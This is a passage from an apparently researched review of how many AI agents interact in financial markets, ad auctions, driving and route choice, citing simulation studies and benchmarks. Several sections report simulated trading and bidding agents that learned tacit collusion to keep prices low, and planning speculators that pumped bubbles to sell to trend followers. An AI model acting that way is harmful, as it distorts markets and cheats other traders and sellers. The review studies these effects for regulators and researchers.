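The researchers then simulated markets with hundreds of agents that make decisions the way these models do. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because all the agents sold everything they held within one decision cycle. Even without an attacker, adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the language model removed both effects.

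These results make the two explanations harder to separate. A shared model can cause agents to sell at the same time, even if nobody has programmed a common risk rule. But the remedies that worked resemble Kohli's, since they change how agents trade without changing their opinions.

Language-model investors do not always act together. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a mutual fund whose investors must decide whether to withdraw their money, knowing that others may withdraw too. Simple trial-and-error learners coordinated well, but they withdrew too often when the fund's assets might default. Language-model investors reasoned about the equilibrium but held different beliefs, so their behavior was harder to predict. Copies of a model may therefore agree about a plain headline but disagree about what other investors will do.

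### Speculators that learn to hold back

Trading agents can also cause problems by cooperating. In the example at the start, 20 copies gain nothing if each places a full order. If each places half an order, the price rises by only 5 points, and each copy gains the equivalent of 2.5 points on a full order. But if one copy places a full order while the rest place half orders, it gains 4.75 points. Human traders usually need to talk to each other to overcome this social dilemma, which is why regulators look for evidence of communication.

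In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), simulated speculators learned to limit their trading without communicating. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which each program estimates what each action earns in each situation and updates the estimate after every trade. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes two ways this happened.

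When random trading by others was light, the programs learned that an aggressive order would push the price past a threshold and trigger aggressive trading by the other programs, so each held back. When random trading was heavy, a few unlucky losses led the programs to stop trading aggressively altogether, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Between these extremes, they competed normally. Both kinds of collusion made prices less informative and shares harder to trade.

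The same three researchers then studied programs that plan, taking into account how a trade now will change the market later. Their simulated market includes trend followers, who buy when prices rise. After good news, the planning speculators bought together and drove the price above the share's value. The trend followers then bought too, and the speculators sold to them before the price fell back.

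This is harder to sustain than holding back. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026) explains that every speculator wants to abandon the plan once a bubble is large, and that the others have no good way to punish whoever abandoned it if no large bubble forms. The programs still found such strategies when trend following was strong. Ouyang and Sui's language models forecast prices from recent changes, so they are the kind of traders these speculators exploit, but none of these experiments put the two in the same market.

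Goldstein argues that the results should carry over to real markets because algorithms, unlike human subjects, have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. That removes one common objection, but the algorithms would still learn something different if a real market rewarded them differently. This could happen if real trend followers changed their habits after repeated losses.

The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) reports related experiments by Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino. In these experiments, each trader learned a sensible strategy, but together the traders made the market more fragile.

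### What happened in real markets

All the crashes and bubbles described so far were simulated. The real cases involve people and older programs. As Kohli recounts, in October 1987 investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion using formulas that called for selling shares as prices fell, and a few institutions did much of the selling. In August 2007, funds that had used statistical models to choose similar positions all cut them at the same time.

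In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within a day. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites a study by Kirilenko and colleagues, which found that the firms that normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers did not change their behavior as prices fell. In 2000, a fake press release cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. When Wang and Saxena gave the same release to their three models, all of them sold everything.

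These cases show that similar rules and false news can move real markets. They fit Kohli's emphasis on automatic selling, but they can't show whether sharing a language model makes matters worse. The evidence on today's agents is about how many people use them. Wang and Saxena cite the broker Robinhood's figure that AI agents were trading more than 150,000 accounts by September 2026. Goldstein notes that there are no available data on which traders use which algorithms, so researchers can't yet tell whether such accounts sell together.

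In *Agents of change*, a speech at a central bankers' forum in June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that if trading agents respond alike to the same triggers, "they could amplify volatility in stress" (Breeden, 2026). According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, Breeden added that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human is unlikely to be able to check every action. The Chinese news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports that Breeden also said investors still use AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though the use of agents could grow quickly.

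Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, gave a similar warning in November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he also raised the possibility of collusion, which Dou and colleagues simulated. In its own assessment later that month, the committee considered what happens when many agents react to similar information (*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, Business Quarter, 2026).

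The Bank is also running its own simulations. Breeden told lawmakers in a letter that the tests would focus on herding that could make selloffs worse, Reuters reported in April (*Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) reports that the Bank is studying this with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, and that possible safeguards include circuit breakers and emergency switches that limit or stop trading. Existing safeguards may not be enough. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline.

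## What happens when many AI agents bid against each other?

Agents in a share market can both buy and sell, and they all see the same price. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid for an item without seeing the other bids. The highest bid wins. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the highest losing bid.

A bidder in a second-price auction doesn't need to forecast its rivals' bids. It should bid what the item is worth to it, say 10. Bidding 8 would change the result only when the best rival bid is between 8 and 10, and the bidder would then miss a profitable purchase. Bidding 12 would change the result only when the best rival bid is between 10 and 12, and the bidder would then pay more than the item is worth.

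In a first-price auction, a bidder that values the item at 10 earns nothing by winning with a bid of 10. To profit, it has to bid less than its value, and how much less depends on what it expects the others to bid.

### When a second bidder uses the same forecast

An agent values an item at 10. Logs of past first-price auctions show that the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. A bid of b therefore wins with probability b/10, and the expected profit is

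(10 − b) × b/10

This is highest at b = 5, where the agent wins half the time and averages 2.5.

Now a second copy of the agent enters the auction, also values the item at 10, and bids 5. The old rivals still outbid both copies half the time. In the other half, the copies tie and a coin toss decides the winner, so each averages 1.25. Either copy could bid 5.01 instead, beat the other, and average almost 2.5 again. The logs were accurate about the old rivals, but the forecast based on them is wrong once two bidders use it.

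Retraining on newer logs doesn't solve the problem. Both copies would raise their bids to 5.01 and tie again, then to 5.02, and so on up to 9.99, where almost no profit is left to share. A backtest on the original logs would still credit each copy with 2.5.

The price war goes this far because both copies value the item equally. Competition reduces profits less when values differ and each bidder knows only its own. If every value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, then in equilibrium each of n bidders bids (n − 1)/n of its value. With two bidders, each bids half its value, which would produce exactly the logs in the example. With three, each bids two-thirds, so an agent with a value of 10 should bid 6.67 and will earn an average of 0.83 per auction.

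In a second-price auction, the copies would also earn less than the logs suggest, but 10 would still be the right bid.

### Bidding for advertisements

Many websites and apps auction their advertising space each time a user opens a page. An advertiser sets a budget and often a target for cost per acquisition, the average amount it will pay for each sale or other result. An automated agent then does the bidding. Yang, Zuo and Kim (2026), in *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling*, describe the usual method, which sets each bid to

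b = αv

Here v is the estimated value of showing the ad to that user, and α is a multiplier that the agent adjusts during the day. If the agent's budget allows an α of up to 1.4 but its cost target allows only 1.1, it uses 1.1.

A budget makes forecasting necessary even under second-price rules. An advertiser that bids its full value every time may run out of money by noon and miss cheaper ad slots in the evening. To pace its spending, it has to predict later prices, which depend on what its rivals will bid and how much money they will have left.

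*AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator of such a market, built from Alibaba's advertising data. In each period, 48 agents compete for more than 500,000 chances to show an ad, spread over 48 time steps. At each step, every agent chooses a multiplier without knowing the others' budgets. The auction uses a generalized second-price rule, which extends the second-price rule to pages with several ad slots.

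An agent's score is the total value it wins, with a penalty if it misses its cost target:

score = value × min(1, (target cost / actual cost)²)

An agent that pays 12.5 per sale against a target of 10 keeps 64% of its value.

### Fixed rivals and responding rivals

Yang, Zuo and Kim used the simulator to test GRM, an agent that predicts how its costs and results will change with the multiplier and picks the highest multiplier that respects both limits. Their main test was non-reactive, like a backtest, so the other 47 advertisers' bids stayed fixed. GRM averaged 33.88 over seven periods, compared with 31.43 for the best of the older methods, which it beat in six of the seven.

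In a further test, the rivals generated their bids as the auctions went along, and the researchers raised the rivals' budgets by 10%.

| Agent | Score before the increase | Drop | Score after the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 33.5 | 7.2% | 31.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 31.2 | 22.6% | 24.2 |
| FTRL | 29.8 | 9.0% | 27.1 |

The Decision Transformer is a sequence model that learns from logs which actions tend to precede a given result. FTRL adjusts its multiplier according to recent spending. The Decision Transformer performed better than FTRL before the increase but worse afterwards, probably because the logs it learned from no longer matched the market. It also missed its limits in 28.7% of cases, up from 10.8%.

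Switching from fixed to responding rivals seems to have affected scores much less than changing the budgets did. With fixed rivals, GRM scored 33.9 and the Decision Transformer 30.8, both close to their scores against responding rivals with normal budgets. This is plausible, because one advertiser out of 48 has little effect on what the others pay. A test with one new agent therefore can't show what would happen if an advertising platform gave that agent to all its customers.

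### PlatformBid

*PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested wider adoption in the same simulator, running each algorithm in three settings. In the first, all 48 advertisers used the algorithm. In the second, 24 used it and the other 24 used a standard Decision Transformer. In the third, all 48 used it and seven had their budgets doubled, as might happen before a big sale.

The table shows average scores for the advertisers using each algorithm. BidFlow is the researchers' own method. GAS and "DT score" are variants of the Decision Transformer, CBD uses a diffusion model, and BCQ uses reinforcement learning on logged data. The researchers repeated all the tests on data in which sales and other results are rare.

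| Algorithm | All 48 | 24 of 48 | Seven doubled budgets | All 48, rare results | 24 of 48, rare results | Seven doubled budgets, rare results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BidFlow | 348 | 313 | 356 | 30.6 | 36.0 | 32.4 |
| GAS | 314 | 316 | 334 | 28.5 | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| DT score | 312 | 322 | 322 | 26.6 | 43.9 | 29.2 |
| CBD | 189 | 230 | 195 | 28.3 | 38.7 | 29.7 |
| BCQ | 170 | 165 | 209 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 22.4 |

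The ranking changed in the mixed market. BidFlow came first whenever all the agents used the same algorithm, with or without the budget shock. In the mixed market it came third on the ordinary data and fifth when results were rare, and DT score came first on both. The scores are averages over five runs, and the tables give no error margins, so the 3% gap between DT score and BidFlow on the ordinary data may be noise. The 22% gap when results were rare is less likely to be noise.

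The change in ranking did not appear on iPinYou, an older set of real advertising logs, where BidFlow beat DT score and CBD in all three settings.

BidFlow also did slightly better than a Decision Transformer in a 13-day trial on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, where it raised revenue by 0.30% and a measure of results by 0.68%. Yang, Lyu and colleagues ran the two algorithms in isolated environments, so if the isolation worked, BidFlow's agents competed mostly with each other. The trial would then resemble the setting where everyone adopts BidFlow, though they liken it to the mixed market.

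### Agents that learn to bid low

Yang, Lyu and colleagues think DT score won the mixed market because it and the standard Decision Transformer bid alike and kept prices low for each other. Earlier work shows that bidders can learn to keep prices low. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, trained two bidders together in a small simulated market. When each learned from its own reward and one had 70% of the money, the richer bidder won about twice as much value as the other. When both learned from their combined reward, the ads went more often to the bidder that valued them more, but both bidders learned to bid low. With the largest budgets, the seller's revenue was 26 to 30, compared with 69 to 85 when they competed.

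The agents in *PlatformBid* had no combined reward, so any cooperation between them would have to come from similar designs and training data. To limit low bidding, the simulator set a floor price at 80% of the lowest winning price in the original data. Raising the floor to 85% cut DT score's result in the mixed market from 43.9 to 25.8, while BidFlow's fell only from 36.0 to 32.0. When all 48 advertisers used DT score, the same change barely affected its result. This is good evidence that DT score's lead in the mixed market depended on low prices.

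The 24 advertisers on the standard algorithm also seem to have benefited. Their scores, calculated from the published averages, were about 28.6 alongside DT score and 17.1 alongside BidFlow.

It is less clear that similar designs were the cause. DT score paid only 63% of its target cost, which Yang, Lyu and colleagues take as a sign of soft competition. But BCQ, which has a different design, paid the same percentage. Comparing the two groups' bids directly would be a better test.

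### Language models with a forecast in hand

A bidder can fail because its forecast is wrong or because it uses a good forecast badly. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to forecast by giving six small reasoning models an item's value and a menu of five or seven bids, each with its estimated chance p of winning. The models only had to find the bid with the largest p × (value − bid), as in the first-price example.

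When reasoning was cut off at 768 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), the models' wrong answers cost 7% to 17% of the profit a calculator would have earned on auctions based on eBay prices. Their wrong answers tended to be the highest bid on the menu, often after the model had worked out that another bid was better. Five of the models closed 91% to 100% of the gap between answering without reasoning and using the calculator when they could use up to 4,096 tokens.

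Even small models can therefore solve this problem if they have enough room to reason. But the models' choices didn't affect the chances of winning. If a platform showed many agents the same estimates and they all picked the best bid, they would repeat the error of the two copies that bid 5.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) reports failures that appear only when agents compete and conditions change. Some agents left themselves no profit by bidding at cost, some gave up, and some hardly revised their bids after a sudden change in preferences. The paper also notes that AucArena, an earlier test of language-model bidders, used only an opponent that followed a fixed rule.

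### Language models, humans and theory

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had three copies of a model bid against each other in seven kinds of auction. They compared the bids with theory and with human results, which they reconstructed from published statistics. The table gives the average distance from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The Claude model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the Gemini model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

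| Auction | Humans | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
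| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

A dash means the model produced fewer than ten usable bids. In a clock auction, the price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay or leave. The last bidder remaining pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder can only roughly estimate its value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

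GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do, but their errors often went in a different direction from people's. In the ordinary second-price auction, about 92% of the human bids that missed the true value were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's were too low. In first-price auctions, people and all three models mostly bid too much.

GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model from 2025, bid almost exactly as theory recommends when values were private. This shows that it knew or could derive the formula, but not that it could forecast its rivals' bids. With three bidders and evenly spread values, the equilibrium is to bid two-thirds of one's value. That is also the best response to two rivals who both overbid by the same proportion, so the model didn't need to work out how much they would overbid. Bids in real auctions rarely follow such a simple pattern.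 Common-value auctions were harder for GPT-5 mini too, because it had to allow for what winning would reveal about the other bidders' estimates.

### Changing the auction to reduce mistakes

A clock auction gives the same result as a sealed-bid second-price auction if everyone plays well, but the right choice is easier to see. A bidder can't lose money by staying in while the price is below its value, and it gains nothing by leaving early. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared the two formats using four models and values from $0 to $49. In the sealed-bid version, Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 below its value on average and GPT-4o $3.30 below. With the clock, these errors shrank to $0.30 and $0.50. The clock did not show when rivals left, so extra information about rivals does not explain the improvement.

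The models' written plans suggest why they bid too low. The most common plan was to bid just under the item's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction but not when a rival's bid sets the price.

Changing the instructions also helped. When Zhu and colleagues told the models that a bid decides whether they win and not what they pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Describing what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. But asking the models to think about what their opponents would do raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. Bidders don't need to forecast their rivals in this auction, and trying to do so apparently distracted the models from the simple rule.

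These two improvements are less certain than they appear, because they fall just short of statistical significance after correcting for all 20 prompts tested. The models are also old, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models already bid close to their values. The same remedies wouldn't work in a first-price auction, because it has no safe bid that a designer could point out.

The rule for closing an auction also affects how much bidders can respond to each other. Shah and colleagues built a market like eBay in which GPT-4o agents could raise their bids over several periods. When the auction ended at a fixed time, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last period, too late for anyone to answer. When a late bid extended the auction, the figure was 7%. The fixed deadline therefore made much of the bidding effectively simultaneous, even though the auction was open.

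### Auctions for several items at once

A traveler who needs a hotel room for three nights may have to win three separate auctions, and two nights are no use without the third. Economists call the risk of winning only part of a set the "exposure problem."

*Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (Osepayshvili, Wellman and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three goods that sell in separate auctions at the same time.

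| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Bidder 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Bidder 3 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Bidders 2 and 3 each want only one good. If all three bidders bid on whatever looks best at current prices, bidder 3 may win good 1 for 7, bidder 2 may win good 3 for 4, and bidder 1 may be left with good 2, which it paid 5 for and can't use. If bidder 1 had known that the three prices would total at least 16, it would have stayed out.

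A bidder needs a price forecast, but the other bidders may be using the same one. Osepayshvili and colleagues therefore look for a self-confirming forecast, one that comes true when all the bidders act on it. They start with an arbitrary forecast, simulate many auctions in which everyone uses it, and take the resulting prices as the next forecast. In 21 of 22 test markets, the forecast stopped changing within 11 rounds of this process.

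A bidder could gain little by abandoning the resulting strategy while the others kept using it. In a market with five bidders and five goods, none of 52 alternatives did better. In 15 of 16 other markets, switching gained less than 2%, and in the remaining one it gained about 5%.

The method failed in the last of the 22 markets, where no such forecast exists. Bidder 1 wants two goods, worth 30 together and nothing separately, while bidder 2 wants only one and would pay 20 for either. To win both, bidder 1 would have to push each price to 20 and pay 40 in total. If bidder 2 buys one good instead, nobody wants the other, so it should cost nothing. But then the pair would cost at most 20, and bidder 1 would want both. The simulated forecasts kept cycling, and bidders who used the average of those forecasts usually lost money.

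### Predicting prices that one's own bids affect

Osepayshvili and colleagues left open how bidders should account for their own effect on prices. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald, 2012) gives an answer for sealed bids, which is that an agent should forecast the highest bid by anyone else, not the sale price. If a rival bids 6 and the agent bids 4 in a second-price auction, the rival wins and pays 4, the amount of the agent's own bid. The recorded price of 4 suggests that a bid of 5 would win, but the agent would have needed to bid more than 6.

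Wellman and colleagues proved that if each bidder's values are private and independent, then in any equilibrium each bidder responds optimally to a correct forecast of the highest rival bid. When goods are worth more together, bidders need these forecasts even under second-price rules, because the value of one good depends on the chance of winning the others.

Their best practical method, LocalBid, sets bids one good at a time. It bids the average value the good would add to whatever else the agent expects to win, then moves to the next good and repeats. In one market it earned 98.8% of the best possible profit. Wellman and colleagues compared 29 to 34 strategies in each of five markets. Versions of LocalBid with self-confirming forecasts were part of the equilibrium in four of the markets and close behind in the fifth.

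To compute a self-confirming forecast, a designer must know the range of values that bidders may have and assume that they all use the same strategy. The two copies that each bid 5 instead assumed that nobody else was using their strategy. In a real market, only some bidders may use the same strategy, so a forecast based on either assumption could be wrong.

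## What happens when driving and routing agents share the road?

A driverless car that misjudges the cars around it can crash, whereas a bidder that misjudges its rivals loses some money and can bid again. Designers therefore make driverless cars cautious, but a car that is too cautious may stop and block everyone behind it.

### Planners that find no safe path

Many driving planners first predict where every other road user will be over the next few seconds, then look for a path that avoids all those places. This can fail when a car tries to join a busy road. Suppose the car needs a four-second gap, and the cars on the main road are two seconds apart. If the planner assumes that they will all hold their speed, it finds no gap, however long it waits. A human driver would edge forward until someone slowed down, but the planner's forecast leaves out that response, so the car keeps waiting.

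Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and it gets worse in a crowd. If each pedestrian has a 20% chance of blocking a given path and they all move independently, the path is clear about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) with ten pedestrians and about 1% of the time with twenty. More accurate predictions help in a crowd but not at the junction, where the cars on the main road will hold their speed as long as the waiting car stays where it is. The forecast therefore keeps coming true, and the planner gets no evidence against it.

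The opposite assumption, that everyone will yield, is dangerous because a planner that makes it will pull out in front of a driver who doesn't give way. Two cars that both plan this way will hit each other. To avoid both errors, a planner has to predict how the others would respond to each move it might make.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, measured how often a stricter safety check leaves a car with no acceptable path. Their program starts from the path that a learned planner proposes, generates several alternatives, and discards any that come too close to another road user's predicted position. When it checked only each road user's most likely movement, it discarded every path in 11.2% of situations. When it checked every movement with a probability of at least 10%, that rose to 22.6%, so Hu and colleagues kept the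 looser check. If no path is left, the car follows the middle of its route while a radar limits its speed. The predictions don't depend on what the car does, so these figures can't show how often a human driver would have got through by edging forward.

The program also rewards progress along the route. In a simulation of 36 routes, removing that reward reduced the average share of a route completed from 75% to 58% and the number of collisions from 10 to 2. Hu and colleagues warn that a planner can look safe because its car stalls before reaching the places where collisions happen.

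### Scoring planners against recorded traffic

The driving simulator nuPlan draws on about 1,300 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Its open-loop test compares the path a planner proposes for the next 8 seconds with the one the human drove. Its closed-loop tests let the planner drive for 15 seconds and score it on progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance from others. The score is usually zero if the planner causes a crash or leaves the road.

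Dauner and colleagues compared planners on 1,118 of these scenarios in 2023. One was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule from 2000 for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the distance to the car ahead and s\* the safe distance. The maximum acceleration is a, and δ sets how sharply the car eases off near its target speed. With a = 1 m/s² and δ = 4, a car at half its target speed accelerates at 0.94 m/s² on an empty road. If another car is ahead at twice the safe distance, the acceleration drops to 0.69 m/s², and at exactly the safe distance the car starts to slow down.

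PDM-Open is a small neural network trained to predict a human driver's path. Its only inputs are the middle line of the route and the car's own recent motion, so it receives no information about other vehicles.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, others replay | Closed-loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
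| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the highest open-loop score of all the planners, even though it ignores the rest of the traffic.

PDM-Open scores poorly in closed-loop tests because its errors build up. Each small error leaves the car in a position slightly unlike those in its training data, which makes the next prediction a little worse, and the car eventually drifts off the road. This could happen on an empty road too. PDM-Open also scored about the same whether the other cars replayed their paths or reacted, so its drop from 86 to 54 is a reason to let the tested car move, but little evidence about whether the others need to respond. IDM had the opposite problem in the open-loop test, where it could lose points for choosing a different lane from the human even if it drove safely there.

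The last row of the table isolates the effect of the others' response, because the tested car follows the same human path in both closed-loop tests. When the others replay their own paths, the car scores 94, losing some points because the simulator's steering doesn't follow the path exactly. When the others react, it scores 80, presumably because they reach each point earlier or later than the original drivers did, so the car's path no longer fits between them.

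PDM-Closed improves on IDM by simulating 15 options, which combine five target speeds with three positions in the lane, for 4 seconds each and picking the best. It assumes that every other road user will keep moving at a constant speed. This kind of forecast can leave a car stuck at a junction, but PDM-Closed still scored 92, compared with 86 without any forecast. Apparently, most of these short scenarios don't require a driver to get others to give way.

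PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed's planned path, but only from two seconds ahead. The simulator's steering uses only the first two seconds of the path, so the two planners drive identically. The correction still raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged all three scores.

### Who drives the other cars?

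In nuPlan's reactive test, the other vehicles follow IDM. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, who built nuPlan, point out in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that this may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. When that planner is tested, its adoption share is in effect close to 100%. PDM-Closed, which builds on IDM, may benefit too.

The non-reactive test replays real drivers, so it partially checks whether the shared rule explains IDM's lead. In the comparison by Karnchanachari and colleagues, IDM beat a learned planner called UrbanDriver by 5 points in replayed traffic and by 9 points in IDM traffic, so the shared rule may explain part of the lead, but not all of it. PDM-Closed did equally well in both kinds of traffic. However, Dauner and colleagues describe the replayed cars as too aggressive and the IDM cars as too passive.

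In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM traffic with traffic generated by a diffusion model, a neural network that produces movements like those of real drivers. They tested planners in both kinds of traffic, on randomly chosen scenarios and on a harder set.

| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
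| PDM-Closed | 92 | 91 | 75 | 67 |
| IDM | 72 | 71 | 62 | 57 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83 | 88 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 79 | 85 | 60 | 73 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 69 | 66 | 52 | 51 |
| The human's recorded path | 76 | 94 | 69 | 86 |

PDM-Closed lost only one point on the random scenarios and kept its lead, but it lost 8 points on the hard ones, where two learned planners overtook it. Peng and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic had inflated the scores of rule-based planners. The results on the hard scenarios support this, but not every learned planner gained from the new traffic, since RasterModel did slightly worse.

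Diffusion-Planner uses the same type of network as the new traffic, so it may benefit from the similarity, as IDM did with the earlier traffic. PlanTF has a different design and gained even more on the hard scenarios, so a shared network type can't fully explain the gains. But PlanTF and the new traffic were both trained to imitate human drivers, and that similarity may also have helped.

The human path's recovery from 76 to 94 comes partly from the test's design, because only the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car respond to it, while the rest replay their recordings. A comparison with IDM gives better evidence that the new traffic is realistic. By one measure, the time cars had left before a possible collision matched the recordings about four times as closely as it did with IDM, although the tested car was running Diffusion-Planner even in that comparison.

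### Driving policies trained by self-play

Self-play is another way to train a car to drive among others that respond to it. In 2025, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple described a policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving among copies of itself, with no human data. It beat earlier planners on three benchmarks, including nuPlan.

A driving simulator supplies many conventions in advance, which may explain why this policy succeeded even though DORA, the Diplomacy agent, learned conventions that human players didn't share. The simulator's map determines which side of the road to use and where the lanes go, and a crash is bad for both cars whatever their habits. The map doesn't include other conventions, such as how far a driver should edge forward before expecting others to yield. The benchmarks used replayed or program-controlled traffic, so they can't show whether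 people would understand the policy's signals.

A planner trained by imitation learns only the driving conventions of the place where its data came from. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver only on recordings from Las Vegas. It scored 57 in reactive tests there and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

In 2024, Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky trained cars by self-play with a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated recorded human drivers, much as piKL does in Diplomacy. In simulation, the cars reached their goals 93% of the time, collided 3% of the time, and drove much like the people in the recordings.

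### A free road that makes every trip slower

Drivers also affect each other through their choice of route. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) studies a small network in which 18 drivers travel from O to D through either L or R.

| Segment | Cost to each driver on it |
|---|---|
| O to L | 10 × the number of drivers on it |
| L to D | 210 |
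| O to R | 210 |
| R to D | 10 × the number of drivers on it |

In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and each pays 10 × 9 + 210 = 300. Anyone who switched would be the tenth driver on the other route and would pay 310.

Now suppose the city opens a free link from L to R. A driver who goes from O to L to R to D avoids both fixed charges. If everyone else stays put, a driver who switches from the L route pays 10 × 9 + 10 × 10 = 190 instead of 300. Even with all 18 drivers on it, a crowded segment costs 180, which is less than the fixed 210. The link therefore saves each driver at least 30 whatever the others do, so everyone takes it, and each pays 180 + 180 = 360.

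This is an example of Braess's paradox, since a free new road has raised everyone's cost by a fifth. The link could have helped a little if few drivers used it. If two took it and the rest split evenly, the cost would be 200 for each of those two and 310 for each of the other sixteen, for an average of just under 298. But each of the sixteen would then want to take the link too.

With the link, drivers don't need to forecast anything, because the same route is best whatever the others do, as confessing is in the prisoner's dilemma. Without it, the best route is the one fewer others choose, so each driver has to guess which that will be.

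### Language-model drivers on the Braess network

Goodyear and colleagues had 18 GPT-4o agents play each version for 40 rounds. They tested eight ways of presenting earlier rounds to the agents. An agent received either the full transcript or a short summary, learned either everyone's routes or only its own, and learned either its payoff or its regret, meaning how much higher its payoff would have been on the best route in that round. The table shows how many of the 18 agents took the link in an average round.

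| What the agent learns about past rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoff, own route only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own route only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

In an earlier experiment by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues, an average of 14.8 out of 18 people took the link. So the same language model can come much closer to equilibrium than people do, or stay much further from it, depending on how the harness describes past rounds. Reporting regret probably helped so much because it almost reveals the best choice: an agent that has taken another route sees after every round that it could have done better.

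Agents that found the link were better at pursuing their own interests but generally ended up with lower payoffs. A score that measures only how close agents come to equilibrium would rank the traffic with the lowest payoffs as the best.

Without the link, the agents had to spread out across the two routes. Averaged over all rounds, each route had close to nine drivers in nearly every version, which looks like equilibrium. But within individual rounds, agents with full transcripts crowded onto one route, and only about 15% took the other. When 15 of the 18 drivers take the same route, each of the 15 pays 360, the same as everyone pays in equilibrium with the link.

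About 40% of the agents given summaries took the quieter route. That is a large improvement, but if 18 drivers each chose by tossing a coin, about 41% would end up on the quieter route on average. Agents with summaries did, however, switch routes much less often than those with full transcripts.

Goodyear and colleagues read some of the agents' reasoning and found that agents with full transcripts often considered only the last round. If all the agents see that one route was nearly empty and move there, it fills up and their forecast turns out wrong, as at the El Farol bar. Agents also switched less when they didn't know the others' routes. This fits the El Farol experiment in which ten agents earned less once they could see each other's past moves. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may depend less on how the harness presents the record.

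### Forty commuters and two roads

Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, had 40 language-model agents choose between two roads every day for 20 days. With f₁ cars on road 1 and f₂ on road 2, the travel times in minutes were

t₁ = 20 + 3f₁ and t₂ = 40 + f₂

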